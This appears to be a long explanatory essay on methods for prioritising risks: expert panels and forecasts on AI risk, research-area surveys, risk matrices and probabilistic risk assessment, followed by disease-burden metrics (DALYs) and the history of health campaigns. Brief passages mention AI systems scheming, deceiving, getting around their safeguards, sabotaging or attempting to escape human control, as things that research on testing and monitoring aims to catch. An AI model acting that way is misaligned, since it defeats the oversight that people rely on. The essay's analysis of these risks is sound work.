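Harm may really be spread widely. The panel's probabilities partly support this, since no risk had much more than a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe and most had at least one in ten. Suppose the five risks in the table were the only ones, and any catastrophe they caused would be equally bad. A funder with 60 units of money and the returns curve from the earlier worked example should spend about 16 units on dangerous capabilities, 15 on weapons and cyberattacks, 12 on power centralisation, 11 on competitive dynamics and 6 on false information.

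But the scale doesn't distinguish between catastrophes above a million deaths, which can differ enormously in size. An attack that killed two million people would score 5, and so would human extinction. If catastrophes from dangerous capabilities were ten times as bad on average as the others, the same funder should spend 52 of its 60 units on that one risk. Because of this ceiling, the scores can't be used to test the main argument for focused programmes, which is that a few harms are vastly worse than the rest.

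Averaging the five levels hides differences below the ceiling too. A risk with a 20% chance of catastrophic harm and an 80% chance of substantial harm has an average severity of 3.4. So does a risk with a 40% chance of severe harm and a 60% chance of substantial harm. But if a catastrophe means a million deaths, a severe harm 10,000 and a substantial one 50, expected deaths are about 200,000 for the first risk and about 4,000 for the second. The average misses this gap because the levels are *ordinal*, which means they rank harms without measuring how far apart they are.

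Something similar probably happened in the real results. False information scored only 0.05 points below dangerous capabilities on severity, but experts put its chance of catastrophe at 13%, compared with 22% for dangerous capabilities. The probabilities are a better guide than the severity scores, but they don't settle the order either, because the confidence intervals for the top four risks overlap heavily. The intervals also show only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how wrong such experts might be as a group.

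#### What counted as a catastrophe

For some experts, financial losses alone were enough to reach the catastrophic level. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed the threshold, which the expert took to be $20 billion a year, presumably because that adds up to $100 billion over five years. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. The same expert asked which level to choose for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, which the scale didn't cover.

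This makes the 10% figures hard to interpret. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, $100 billion is worth 10,000 lives, a hundredth of the million deaths at the same severity level. A "catastrophic" financial loss could be much less bad than a "severe" harm that killed 500,000 people. The MIT team's own summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most established risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That's a reasonable reaction to a 10% chance of a million deaths. It's less obviously reasonable for a 10% chance of losing $100 billion, which the world might lose to ordinary crime.

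The ranking also mixes causes with outcomes. Competitive dynamics causes harm mostly through unsafe systems, and that harm could equally count under dangerous capabilities. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, reasoning that it directly causes other harms, especially racing and unsafe deployment. A single disaster could therefore raise the scores of three or four risks and bring those scores closer together. Adding up the expected harms of all 24 risks would be a mistake for the same reason, since the total could count one disaster several times.

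#### Who did the rating

Experts scored only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. This is sensible, because few people understand both bioweapons and hiring software, but it means that differences between two risks' scores partly reflect differences between the people who rated them. If specialists in one field are more anxious than specialists in another, the risk they rate will rank higher even if it is no worse.

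The whole panel may also lean towards concern, because people who choose to answer a survey about AI risk probably worry about it more than those who don't. The researchers invited 826 people through channels they could track, and 163 of them took part. Others nominated themselves through a public form.

Averages don't show how much the panel disagreed. The experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. An average of 20% could mean that every expert said 20%, or that a quarter said 80% and the rest said zero. In the second case, it would be very valuable to find out which group is right.

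These problems make the close scores weak evidence that harm is evenly spread, but the scores are still decent evidence that many specialists think their own field could produce very large losses within five years. A funder who leaves out power centralisation or competitive dynamics should at least have a reason.

### What worried the experts most

All 272 experts in the study also saw all 24 risks and picked up to three that concerned them most, which avoids the problem of different people rating different risks. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27% of experts, followed by power centralisation (24%). Disinformation and influence, loss of consensus reality, and dangerous capabilities were each chosen by about 22%. If everyone had picked three at random, each risk would have got 12.5%. The experts therefore favoured some risks over others, but nearly three-quarters of them didn't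 choose even the most popular one.

Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 8th among the experts' top concerns but only 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside the experts' own fields may have been more salient to them, or that they cared about harms the severity scale didn't fully capture.

The second explanation seems plausible, judging by the experts' comments. One described overreliance as a gradual erosion of human judgement that becomes very hard to reverse. The scale's ten kinds of harm don't cover lost skills or weaker relationships, and much of the damage might come after 2030. Another expert chose loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it over the next five years, when there might still be time to prevent the worst outcomes. That judgement concerns where effort is needed as well as how severe the harm would be, so funders should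 arguably take it into account.

AI welfare is an even clearer example of how a scale can determine a ranking. The scale did not cover harm to AI systems themselves, and the experts struggled to adapt it. The researchers left this risk out of their main charts and warned against treating its low ratings as evidence that it is unimportant.

### What forecasting tournaments add

Forecasting tournaments provide a check on panels like this one because some participants have a record of accurate predictions. The best known, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people who have been unusually good at predicting near-term events.

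According to *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert put the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%, and the chance of human extinction at 6%. The median superforecaster put them at 9% and 1%. The organisers rewarded participants for persuading each other as well as for thoughtful forecasts, but *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reports that their beliefs hardly converged.

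Saeri and colleagues put the tournaments' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The Delphi panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities, 21.5%, is about 60 times the top of that range. But a person could consistently believe both estimates, because the tournament Saeri and colleagues use as their example required around 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study required one million deaths or a large enough financial loss.

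A closer comparison is a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. The Delphi researchers describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. This agreement is reassuring about the general level of concern, but an order of magnitude is a wide margin for setting a budget. Under the returns curve in the worked example, a tenfold lower estimate of a harm justifies spending 46 fewer units on it, if the funder still leaves the same amount of harm in each failure mode.

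Disagreement about a single risk can be far greater than any gap in the Delphi ranking. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 22 people who disagreed about how dangerous AI is. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the 0.12% estimated by the sceptical group, who were mainly superforecasters. Choosing which group to believe would matter much more to a funder than choosing between the first and fifth risks on the Delphi panel's list.

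The superforecasters may not deserve more trust here. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews an experiment by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were the furthest off. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt made the best-calibrated forecasts.

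This is a reason to raise the superforecasters' risk estimates somewhat, because people who underestimate how quickly AI improves may also underestimate how soon it becomes dangerous. It doesn't show that the concerned experts are right, since predicting a test score is very different from predicting a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, says in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that it plans to use questions that resolve by 2030 to check whether people who forecast well in the short run also do so over five to eight years. Forecasts for 2100 can't be checked this way in time for the results to be useful.

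The 2022 tournament was also better suited to comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics than to ranking AI failure modes. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel comes closer to such a ranking. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts, superforecasters and members of the public answer separate questions about AI killing more than 10% of humanity, smaller harmful events, losses from cybercrime, and democracies becoming less democratic. Asking about each in its own units avoids the Delphi study's awkward conversion between money and lives. A funder then has to choose its own conversion, which makes the choice explicit.

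### Ranking research areas instead of harms

A ranking of harms does not settle which work to fund. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) addressed this question for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation. Its 53 respondents rated subsets of 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, using two five-point scales from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

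For importance, the statement was that solving an area's core problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic impact. For tractability, it was that an extra $10 million or so over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. The researchers multiplied the two average scores to get a "promise" score of up to 25. The top six areas were:

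| Research area | Importance (ratings) | Tractability (ratings) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
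| Testing for cyberattack abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

The survey's main weakness is its small number of ratings. The researchers invited 515 people and about one in ten answered, which left an average of roughly five assessments per area. They dropped 29 areas that had fewer than three ratings for importance or tractability. The top area had the minimum of three ratings for importance. If one of those three people had answered "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", the area would have fallen from first place to sixth. The published top 15 also includes two areas whose tractability scores, 3.86 and 3.50, are below the survey's cut-off of 4.

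Self-interest may also have skewed the ratings. The researchers recruited mainly by inviting people who had written papers that exemplified each area, and then encouraged respondents to rate the areas they knew. Many may therefore have been judging whether their own field deserved $10 million, but nobody could check because the answers were anonymous. This may help explain why 52 of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable.

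The results for detecting hidden abilities and for monitoring agents deserve more weight than those for the top-ranked areas, because more people rated them. The general preference for testing and monitoring over theory is more believable than the exact order, since nine of the top 15 areas involve evaluation, detection or monitoring. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional.

#### Why the two kinds of ranking differ

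Research areas don't match failure modes one to one. Testing whether AI models help people with weapons addresses one group of failure modes, while monitoring AI agents could catch fraud, sabotage, data theft and attempts to escape human control. So a research area can rank highly because it helps a little with many harms, even if nobody ranks any of those harms at the top.

Some harms have no technical research area that could prevent them. The survey left out governance and social research, which are the most likely to help with power centralisation and competitive dynamics, so it provided little information on either problem. Both were in the Delphi panel's top five, but a funder who used only the research ranking might conclude that they were unimportant.

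Which areas to fund first also depends on the size of the grant. Respondents rated access control and protection against tampering with AI systems' interfaces 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability. Security of the supply chain, meaning the software and hardware that go into a model, got 4.57 and 3.00. The researchers suggest that such work needs larger and longer programmes than $10 million over two years. A government with $500 million could reasonably start with areas that a small foundation should avoid.

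Asking about an *additional* $10 million was a good choice, because it prompts people to think about marginal cost-effectiveness. But the answers show how strongly respondents agree that progress would be "significant", not how much harm they think it would prevent. A researcher should strongly agree that an area is important if they are certain it would prevent a disaster with 200 deaths, but they might answer "neutral" for an area they think has a small chance of preventing extinction, even though the second area has a far higher expected value.

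### Risk matrices

A *risk matrix* is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. An assessor puts each risk in a cell, and the cell's colour or score determines the risk's priority. Many versions number the levels on each side from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get the score, as the research survey did with importance and tractability.

Multiplying likelihood and severity levels can give badly wrong rankings when the levels stand for very unequal amounts. Suppose likelihood levels 1 to 5 mean a chance of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Suppose also that severity levels 1 to 5 mean 1, 100, 10,000, 1 million and 100 million deaths.

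| Risk | Likelihood level | Severity level | Matrix score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, small harm | 5 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Occasional, medium harm | 4 | 3 | 12 | 100 |
| Rare, enormous harm | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |

Multiplying the likelihood and severity levels gives the rare disaster the same score as the small harm, although the disaster's expected harm is 1,000 times as large. The disaster also ranks below the medium harm, which has a hundredth of its expected harm. This happens because each step up in level multiplies the likelihood by 10 or the severity by 100, so the level numbers behave like logarithms and should be added instead of multiplied. If L is the likelihood level and S the severity level, the expected number of deaths here is 10^(L + 2S − 8). Ranking the risks by L + 2S puts them in the right order, with scores of 9 for the small harm, 10 for the medium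 harm and 12 for the rare disaster.

Wide bands make a risk matrix imprecise, and better arithmetic can't fix that. If each likelihood level covers a tenfold range and each severity level a hundredfold range, two risks in the same cell can differ in expected harm by almost a factor of 1,000. Narrower bands would help only if the assessor knew enough to choose between them.

A matrix also assigns each risk to a single cell, although most failure modes can cause harms of many sizes. An AI-assisted cyberattack might close a shop's website for an afternoon or cut off a country's electricity. An assessor who rates the typical case will miss most of the expected harm, and one who rates the worst case may pair its severity with the likelihood of the typical case. The Delphi study handled this better by letting experts spread their 100 points over several severity levels, but its severity score then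 reduced their answers to one number.

Risk matrices are still useful for separating likely, severe harms from unlikely, minor ones. They are least reliable for comparing common, small harms with rare, enormous ones, which is the comparison that divides focused programmes from comprehensive ones.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

*Probabilistic risk assessment* estimates a risk from a chain of events instead of placing it in a cell of a grid. Engineers developed it for systems such as spacecraft and nuclear power plants, where disasters are too rare to estimate their frequency by counting them. Suppose a pipe in a reactor breaks once in 1,000 years, the main cooling system then fails one time in 100, and the backup fails one time in 10. Multiplying these rates gives one meltdown in a million years. Engineers can also calculate how much a better backup would reduce the risk.

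The calculation assumes that the failures are independent once the pipe has broken. The true risk might be much higher if a single event, such as a flood, could knock out both cooling systems (a *common-cause failure*). Good analysts look for such events and include them in the model.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version of probabilistic risk assessment for general-purpose AI. An assessor works through a list covering what the system can do, what it knows, what tools and access it has, and which parts of society it could affect. The assessor imagines each item at its highest plausible level, with everything else unchanged, and asks what new harms become possible. For example, a model with moderate reasoning ability might become dangerous if it had expert knowledge of pathogens.

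The assessor also considers harm from both competence, such as carrying out a harmful plan well, and incompetence, such as failing at a task on which somebody's life depends. The assessor then traces how each hazard could lead to harm in the world and estimates its likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. Reference tables help different assessors use the bands consistently. The assessor records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

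The method deliberately favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, because they think existing assessments keep returning to the same risks. This is a sound argument for looking widely before choosing priorities, and it is compatible with focusing on a few risks afterwards. A developer might take a few weeks to assess hundreds of possible hazards roughly, then spend most of its budget on the three worst.

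#### Why the numbers are weaker for AI

Nuclear engineers can often measure how frequently a pump or valve fails and combine such rates, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates. An AI system may also find ways around its safeguards that its designers never considered. New training or tools can change the system's behaviour after the assessment, so last year's estimate may not apply.

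Tests of the system fill only part of the gap. Testers who get a model to help with a cyberattack know that it can, but testers who fail may not have found the right prompt. Tests therefore give a lower limit on what the model can do, and an assessment that treats that limit as the full extent will understate the danger.

Errors can also build up when an estimate multiplies several probabilities. The risk of a biological attack, for example, might depend on four steps: a model gives someone a workable plan, the developer's safeguards fail to stop it, the person obtains the materials, and the attack succeeds. If the estimate for each step is ten times too high, the final probability will be 10,000 times too high. If the errors are independent and each is typically a factor of ten, some will cancel, but the result will still typically be off by a factor of about 100. That could easily move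 a risk from the top of a list to the bottom.

Adding up the chains can also count the same risk more than once, because Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let their categories overlap so that assessors are less likely to miss something. The same attack could appear under biological knowledge, planning ability and access to laboratory equipment. Assessors have to remove these duplicates before adding up the risks, or the failure modes with the most entries will look the most dangerous.

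For AI, the written chain of steps is probably more useful than the final number. A critic can dispute one step, such as how hard it is to obtain the materials, without rejecting the whole estimate. The chain also shows where a safeguard might break it, which a severity score or a matrix cell cannot do. Developers and regulators assessing a particular system will probably benefit most. To divide a budget among whole fields, a funder would need assessments of many systems, made with the same bands and assumptions.

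## How does health policy rank diseases by burden?

*Disease burden* is the health that a population loses to each disease, and health planners generally measure it over a single year. Counting deaths would be simpler, but it would miss most of the harm from conditions such as depression and blindness, which disable many people and kill few. It would also treat the deaths of a newborn and a 90-year-old as equal losses.

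The usual unit of burden is the *disability-adjusted life year*, or DALY, which is one year of healthy life lost to early death or illness. Each year of illness counts as a fraction of a lost year, called the *disability weight*, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as being dead.

DALYs = (deaths × years lost per death) + (years lived with the disease × disability weight)

The years lost to a death depend on how long the person could have lived. *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) gives examples from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates the burden of each disease. The study's 2015 edition set the ideal lifespan at 86.6 years, so a death at birth counted as 86.6 DALYs and a death at age 20 as 66.6. The 2010 edition gave tuberculosis a weight of 0.331, so living with it for ten years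 counted as 3.31 DALYs. On these figures, one death at age 20 counts as much as about 200 years of living with tuberculosis.

The study uses the same ideal lifespan for every country, so a child's death in a poor country counts as much as one in a rich country, where children can expect to live much longer.

### Where disability weights come from

The study's first weights, from the 1990s, came from *person trade-off* questions. One such question might ask how many people doctors would have to cure of a condition for a year to do as much good as keeping 1,000 healthy people alive for a year. If someone answers 5,000, the condition's weight is 1,000/5,000, or 0.2. Most respondents were public health professionals at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting and at training workshops, according to *Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* (Mathers, Ezzati and Lopez, 2007). Later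 editions used surveys of the general public, which describe two people and ask which is healthier.

Errors in the weights matter most for mild conditions that affect many people. Schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, had a weight of only about 0.006 in the estimates for 2002. But almost 250 million people had it, so it caused about 1.5 million DALYs of disability. A weight of 0.012 would have moved it from fifth to second among the 13 tropical diseases, other than malaria, that Mathers and colleagues list. They acknowledge that no method of setting weights is precise at such low levels.

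### How burden entered health policy

Ghana's health planners ranked about 50 causes of lost healthy life in the late 1970s, but the approach became influential through the World Bank. The Bank commissioned the first Global Burden of Disease study, which Christopher Murray at Harvard and Alan Lopez at WHO carried out with more than 100 other scientists. The study provided the basis for the Bank's *World Development Report 1993: Investing in Health*. *From instinct to evidence*, an account of how Chile uses health data, describes the packages of public health measures and essential clinical care that the Bank proposed. From the start, the Bank based these packages on both disease burden and the cost-effectiveness of treatments.

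The results surprised many policymakers, who were used to statistics on deaths. Depression ranked fourth worldwide in 1990, ahead of heart disease, stroke and tuberculosis, and road injuries were in the top ten. Governments soon wanted their own figures. In Chile, a health minister who was also an economist ordered a national study based on Chilean data instead of the World Bank's models. The ministry also studied what Chileans wanted from health care, which DALYs do not measure.

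The first Global Burden of Disease study covered 106 conditions in eight world regions, as Bhutta (2025) notes in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*. The current one covers 375 diseases and injuries in 204 countries and territories. WHO produces separate Global Health Estimates. The latest, released in October, cover 2000 to 2023 (WHO, 2026).

Many countries don't record every death or count every case, so the researchers fill the gaps with statistical models rather than treat an uncounted disease as if it did no harm. But some of the figures are based on little evidence, particularly in Africa. Mathers and colleagues put the uncertainty in malaria deaths at around 30%, and thought such gaps in the evidence probably mattered far more for setting priorities than the disputes over disability weights.

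### How concentrated the burden is

The world lost about 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, according to Hay, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*. Early death accounted for 65% of the total and disability for the other 35%. Five causes made up a quarter of it:

| Cause | DALYs in 2023 (millions) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
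| Ischaemic heart disease (blocked or narrowed heart arteries) | 193 | 6.9% |
| Neonatal disorders, such as complications of premature birth | 170 | 6.1% |
| Stroke | 157 | 5.6% |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 98.7 | 3.5% |
| Diabetes | 90.2 | 3.2% |

These five causes account for a large share of the burden, but a health service that treated only them would ignore three-quarters of it. The top five causes in the 2002 estimates made up a similar share, 27%, although heart disease and stroke were not among them. The order at the top is less certain than it appears in the table, because the range for heart disease (176 to 209 million) overlaps with the range for neonatal disorders (159 to 183 million).

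How concentrated the burden is depends on how researchers group diseases. If they counted heart disease and stroke as one cause, it would account for 12.5% of the burden, clearly more than any other cause. Grouping by *risk factor*, something that makes disease more likely, changes the list even more. In the 2002 ranking of diseases, malnutrition came 19th, with 17 million DALYs. In a ranking of risk factors for 2000, underweight among mothers and children came first, with 137 million. The figures differ so much because undernourished children often die of infections, and researchers count those deaths under pneumonia or diarrhoea in the disease ranking. A planner who used only that ranking could easily overlook the value of feeding people.

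### Why the largest burden may not come first

Suppose disease A kills 1,000 people a year, each of whom loses 30 years of life. Disease B kills nobody, but it disables 200,000 people for a year at a disability weight of 0.2. With $3 million, a government could prevent half of A but only 5% of B.

| Disease | Burden (DALYs) | DALYs averted with $3 million | Cost per DALY averted |
|---|---|---|---|
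| A | 30,000 | 15,000 | $200 |
| B | 40,000 | 2,000 | $1,500 |

B has the larger burden, but the first $3 million should go to A, whatever disability weight B is given. With a weight of 0.1, B's burden would fall to 20,000 DALYs, below A's. With a weight of 1, it would be 200,000 DALYs, nearly seven times A's, but averting a DALY from B would still cost $300.

A would eventually stop being the better choice, because returns diminish. If each further $3 million halved A's remaining burden, the cost per DALY would rise to $400, then $800, then $1,600. The fourth $3 million should therefore go to B, by the rule of equal marginal returns.

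Some health economists concluded that burden estimates were the wrong tool for setting priorities. In *Priority setting in health care*, Mooney, Irwig and Leeder (1997) objected that these estimates emphasised "the big problems rather than the best buys". They wanted planners to start from current spending and ask whether moving $1 million from one programme to another would do more good, and whether the result would be fair. A serious disease that nobody can treat would then get little money for treatment, however large its burden. They also pointed out that the best buy might be a service that helps people with many different diseases, which a ranking of diseases would not reveal.

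Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in *Guest editorial*, added that calculating burden takes up the time of scarce analysts, particularly in developing countries, who could be working out which treatments give good value. Two years earlier, in *Burden of illness estimates for priority setting*, Wiseman and Mooney (1998) had returned to a debate from about a decade before and worried that interest in such estimates was reviving. The economist Alan Williams also questioned the global study, asking in *Calculating the global burden of disease* (1999) whether it was time for a "strategic reappraisal". The study's two founders responded in *Progress and directions in refining the Global Burden of Disease approach* (2000).

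People who rank diseases tend to leave out cost-effectiveness. *Prioritisation processes for programme implementation and evaluation in public health* (2023) reviews eight studies that ranked diseases or risk factors. All eight used burden as a criterion, and none used cost-effectiveness. This is partly unavoidable, because a disease has no cost-effectiveness until somebody proposes a way to treat or prevent it. Planners who want value for money should therefore rank programmes instead of diseases. Of the 24 studies in the review that ranked programmes or policies, 20 considered how much each would improve health.

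### What burden estimates are good for

Mathers and colleagues, one of whom co-founded the global study, reply that the economists misrepresented its purpose. They agree that setting priorities also requires information on cost-effectiveness, equity and social values, and note that the study's researchers put substantial effort into cost-effectiveness from the beginning. But they report that DALY rankings led WHO to do more on tobacco control and injury prevention. Those may have been excellent decisions, but the economists had some reason to worry that agencies would act on the rankings.

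Burden estimates help with the cost-effectiveness calculation. In the example, a planner can't convert "half of A" into 15,000 DALYs without knowing how many people A kills and at what ages. But the planner doesn't need to know where A ranks among 375 diseases, and could sometimes measure a programme's benefits directly.

Estimating every disease together also guards against exaggeration. If a child with malaria dies of pneumonia, campaigners for each disease may count the death, and separate studies can add up to more deaths than there were. The global study makes the deaths assigned to each cause add up to the actual total. Murray has argued that even uncertain estimates usually produce better plans than ideology, special interests or crude statistics would. This is probably right, but it doesn't show that burden estimates are a better use of analysts' time than studies of treatments.

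A burden ranking seems most useful for deciding what to investigate. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder accept that the size of a health problem might help decide where to review the evidence on treatments first, but they think people usually know the size well enough already. Depression's high rank in 1990 came as a surprise, which suggests otherwise. Someone who learns that depression is a huge problem should look for cheap ways to treat it and fund them only if they are good value.

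Workshop participants in *Exploring the ethics of global health research priority-setting* (2018) suggested need as a criterion for setting research priorities, but recognised that burden alone was not enough. If a disease has a large burden and a cheap, effective cure, better clinics may help more than research. Mooney, Irwig and Leeder would apply their marginal test to research too, but they admit that the value of an extra research dollar is harder to establish. They would reserve some money for informed hunches.

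### How much cost-effectiveness varies

The economists' objection matters in practice because treatments differ widely in cost per DALY. The Disease Control Priorities project, a joint effort of the World Bank, WHO and the US National Institutes of Health, set out to compare treatments on this measure. 80,000 Hours describes a comparison based on the project's estimates, in which the best treatments, such as childhood vaccinations, were about 10 times as cost-effective as the average, 60 times the median and 15,000 times the worst.

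Some of the variation is within a single disease. Drugs for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer related to AIDS, are expensive and bring a small benefit. For the same money, antiviral therapy would prevent over 10 times as much ill health, and preventing mothers from passing on HIV during pregnancy is another four times cheaper. Ways of spending money on HIV/AIDS therefore differ in cost-effectiveness by at least 40 times, but the disease has only one place in a burden ranking.

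By comparison, the burden of the top cause in 2002 was only six times that of the 20th. A planner choosing among the world's leading health problems could therefore gain more by picking the right treatment than the right disease. The most extreme ratios deserve some scepticism, since the original analysis overstated the top result and real costs vary from place to place. But even if the best treatment beat the median by a factor of 10 instead of 60, that gap would still be larger than most differences in burden between leading diseases.

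### Ethical objections to DALYs

#### Age

The first Global Burden of Disease study gave more weight to a year of a young adult's life than to a year in early childhood or old age. Murray and Lopez based this weighting partly on evidence that many people share the preference, and partly on young adults' economic contribution. They also discounted future life by 3% a year. With both adjustments, a death in infancy counted as 33 DALYs and a death between ages 5 and 20 as around 36.

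By 2015 the study counted every lost year equally. A death in infancy had gone from counting as slightly less bad than a death at 20 to counting as 30% worse, only because the researchers had changed their values. A planner who relies on DALYs adopts these value judgements, perhaps without noticing.

Murray and Lopez discounted future years to avoid the conclusion that the whole health budget should go to research and eradication. Eradicating a disease would help every later generation, so if future years count in full, even a small chance of success could be worth more than all the treatment a health service could provide today. Discounting avoids this conclusion by treating the later years of a child's life as less valuable than the earlier ones, which is hard to defend for its own sake.

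#### Disability

Disability advocates object that DALYs imply that disabled people's lives are worth less. Mathers and colleagues answer that a disability weight measures lost health and how much people want to prevent a condition, not the value or well-being of anyone who has it. This is a good answer when researchers use DALYs only to measure burden.

It is less convincing when a health service uses DALYs to decide whose life to save. Suppose two people would each live another 40 years if doctors saved them, one in full health and the other with a permanent disability of weight 0.4. On a strict calculation, saving the first averts 40 DALYs and saving the second only 24, because the second person's remaining years include 16 DALYs of disability. A health service can refuse to make this distinction, and many people would think it should, but then it is no longer simply minimising DALYs.

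The philosopher John Broome has proposed measuring the burden of disease by its effect on people's well-being instead of their health. *Health, well-being, and measuring the burden of disease* (2012) objects that many people with paraplegia adapt and live excellent lives, so Broome's measure would hardly count paraplegia as a burden for them. The case for preventing or curing it would then depend mainly on things like the cost of adapting and of accommodating disabled people. The paper concludes that paraplegia is a significant disability no matter how happy people with it are.

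#### Rare conditions and the worst off

Adding up DALYs can put a mild, common condition ahead of a terrible, rare one. Suppose a disease kills 100 five-year-olds a year, each of whom loses 80 years of life. Its burden is 8,000 DALYs. A minor ailment with a disability weight of 0.01 that affects a million people for a year has a burden of 10,000.

Ranking by cost-effectiveness removes part of this problem. If a $1,000 treatment saves one of those children, it costs $12.50 per DALY, no matter how few children have the disease. Rarity still matters when somebody has to develop the treatment first, because the development cost is spread over few patients.

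DALYs also take no account of who benefits, and considering cost-effectiveness doesn't fix this. Giving 100 people an extra tenth of a healthy year each counts the same as giving one dying person ten more healthy years. Someone who thinks the worst off should come first could multiply that group's DALYs by, say, 1.5. The dying children's 8,000 DALYs would then count as 12,000 and outrank the minor ailment. But health data can't show whether 1.5 is the right number.

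Defenders of burden estimates accept this, and Mathers and colleagues say that using DALYs doesn't commit anyone to maximising total health. *Priority setting of health interventions* (2006) argues for weighing several criteria instead of relying on one. The weights may also differ between countries. Mooney and Wiseman (2000), in *World Health Report 2000*, challenged WHO for implying that all health systems share the same values. Their objection is a reason to ask the public, as Chile did.

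#### People who do not exist yet

DALYs become harder to interpret when a health programme affects who is born. During the Zika epidemic, health agencies encouraged some couples to delay pregnancy because the virus can cause microcephaly, a condition in which babies have small heads and underdeveloped brains. Campbell points out that a couple who waited had a different child from the one they would otherwise have had, so the delay averted DALYs without making any particular child healthier.

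One response is that health policy should bring the world closer to a state in which everyone lives a long life free of disease. This leads to a strange result for infertility. Suppose treating a couple averts 5 DALYs for them, and they have a child who lives in good health to 80. The child dies 6.6 years short of the ideal lifespan, which counts as 6.6 DALYs, so the treatment adds 1.6 DALYs to the world's burden.

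Campbell also considers the simpler aim of maximising the number of healthy years people live, including the years of people who would not otherwise exist. This aim handles both cases sensibly, but a programme can then count as improving health just by increasing the population. Campbell still thinks it is the best of the three for judging threats of human extinction, which a commission set up by the medical journal The Lancet now plans to assess in DALYs. A measure of how far people fall short of ideal health would show no burden once nobody was left alive.

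## What happened when health programmes targeted a few diseases?

Health agencies ran both focused and comprehensive programmes long before anyone could rank diseases in DALYs. From the 1950s to the 1970s, WHO fought malaria and smallpox with vertical programmes, which had their own staff and money. In 1978, governments agreed to work towards general care for everyone. Within a year, two researchers proposed a short list of cheap treatments as a stopgap, and in the 1980s UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, promoted a similar list around the world.

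### Malaria and smallpox

WHO launched its campaign to eradicate malaria in 1955. Teams sprayed the inside walls of houses with the insecticide DDT, so that mosquitoes resting there after a bite would die before they could infect anyone else. If this stopped transmission for a few years, the parasite would die out in people and the spraying could end. The plan worked in much of Europe and parts of Asia and the Americas, though WHO barely attempted it in most of tropical Africa. Sri Lanka cut its cases from nearly 3 million in 1946 to 17 in 1963, then scaled back the spraying. In 1969 it recorded more than half a million cases, and WHO gave up on global eradication the same year. Mosquitoes in many places had become resistant to DDT, and many countries had too few ordinary clinics to notice new cases once the spraying teams had left.

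WHO stepped up its smallpox campaign in 1967, when the disease was killing around 2 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, after an effort that cost about $300 million. But smallpox was an unusually good target. It infects only humans, it gives almost everyone who catches it a visible rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protects people for years. Vaccinators could find an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it instead of reaching the whole population.

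The disappearance of a disease is about as clear as results in public health get. It is much weaker evidence for vertical programmes in general, because the same agency had organised the malaria campaign along similar lines, with different results. The difference probably had more to do with the diseases than with how the campaigns were organised.

### The promise of care for everyone

In *Selective primary health care*, Newell (1988), who had directed WHO's work on health services in the 1970s, traces the movement for primary health care indirectly to the failure against malaria. According to a history by Cueto (2004), other influences included missionary clinics and China's "barefoot doctors", villagers who provided mostly preventive care where they lived. In September 1978, delegates from 134 governments met at Alma-Ata, in what is now Kazakhstan, and approved a declaration by acclamation.

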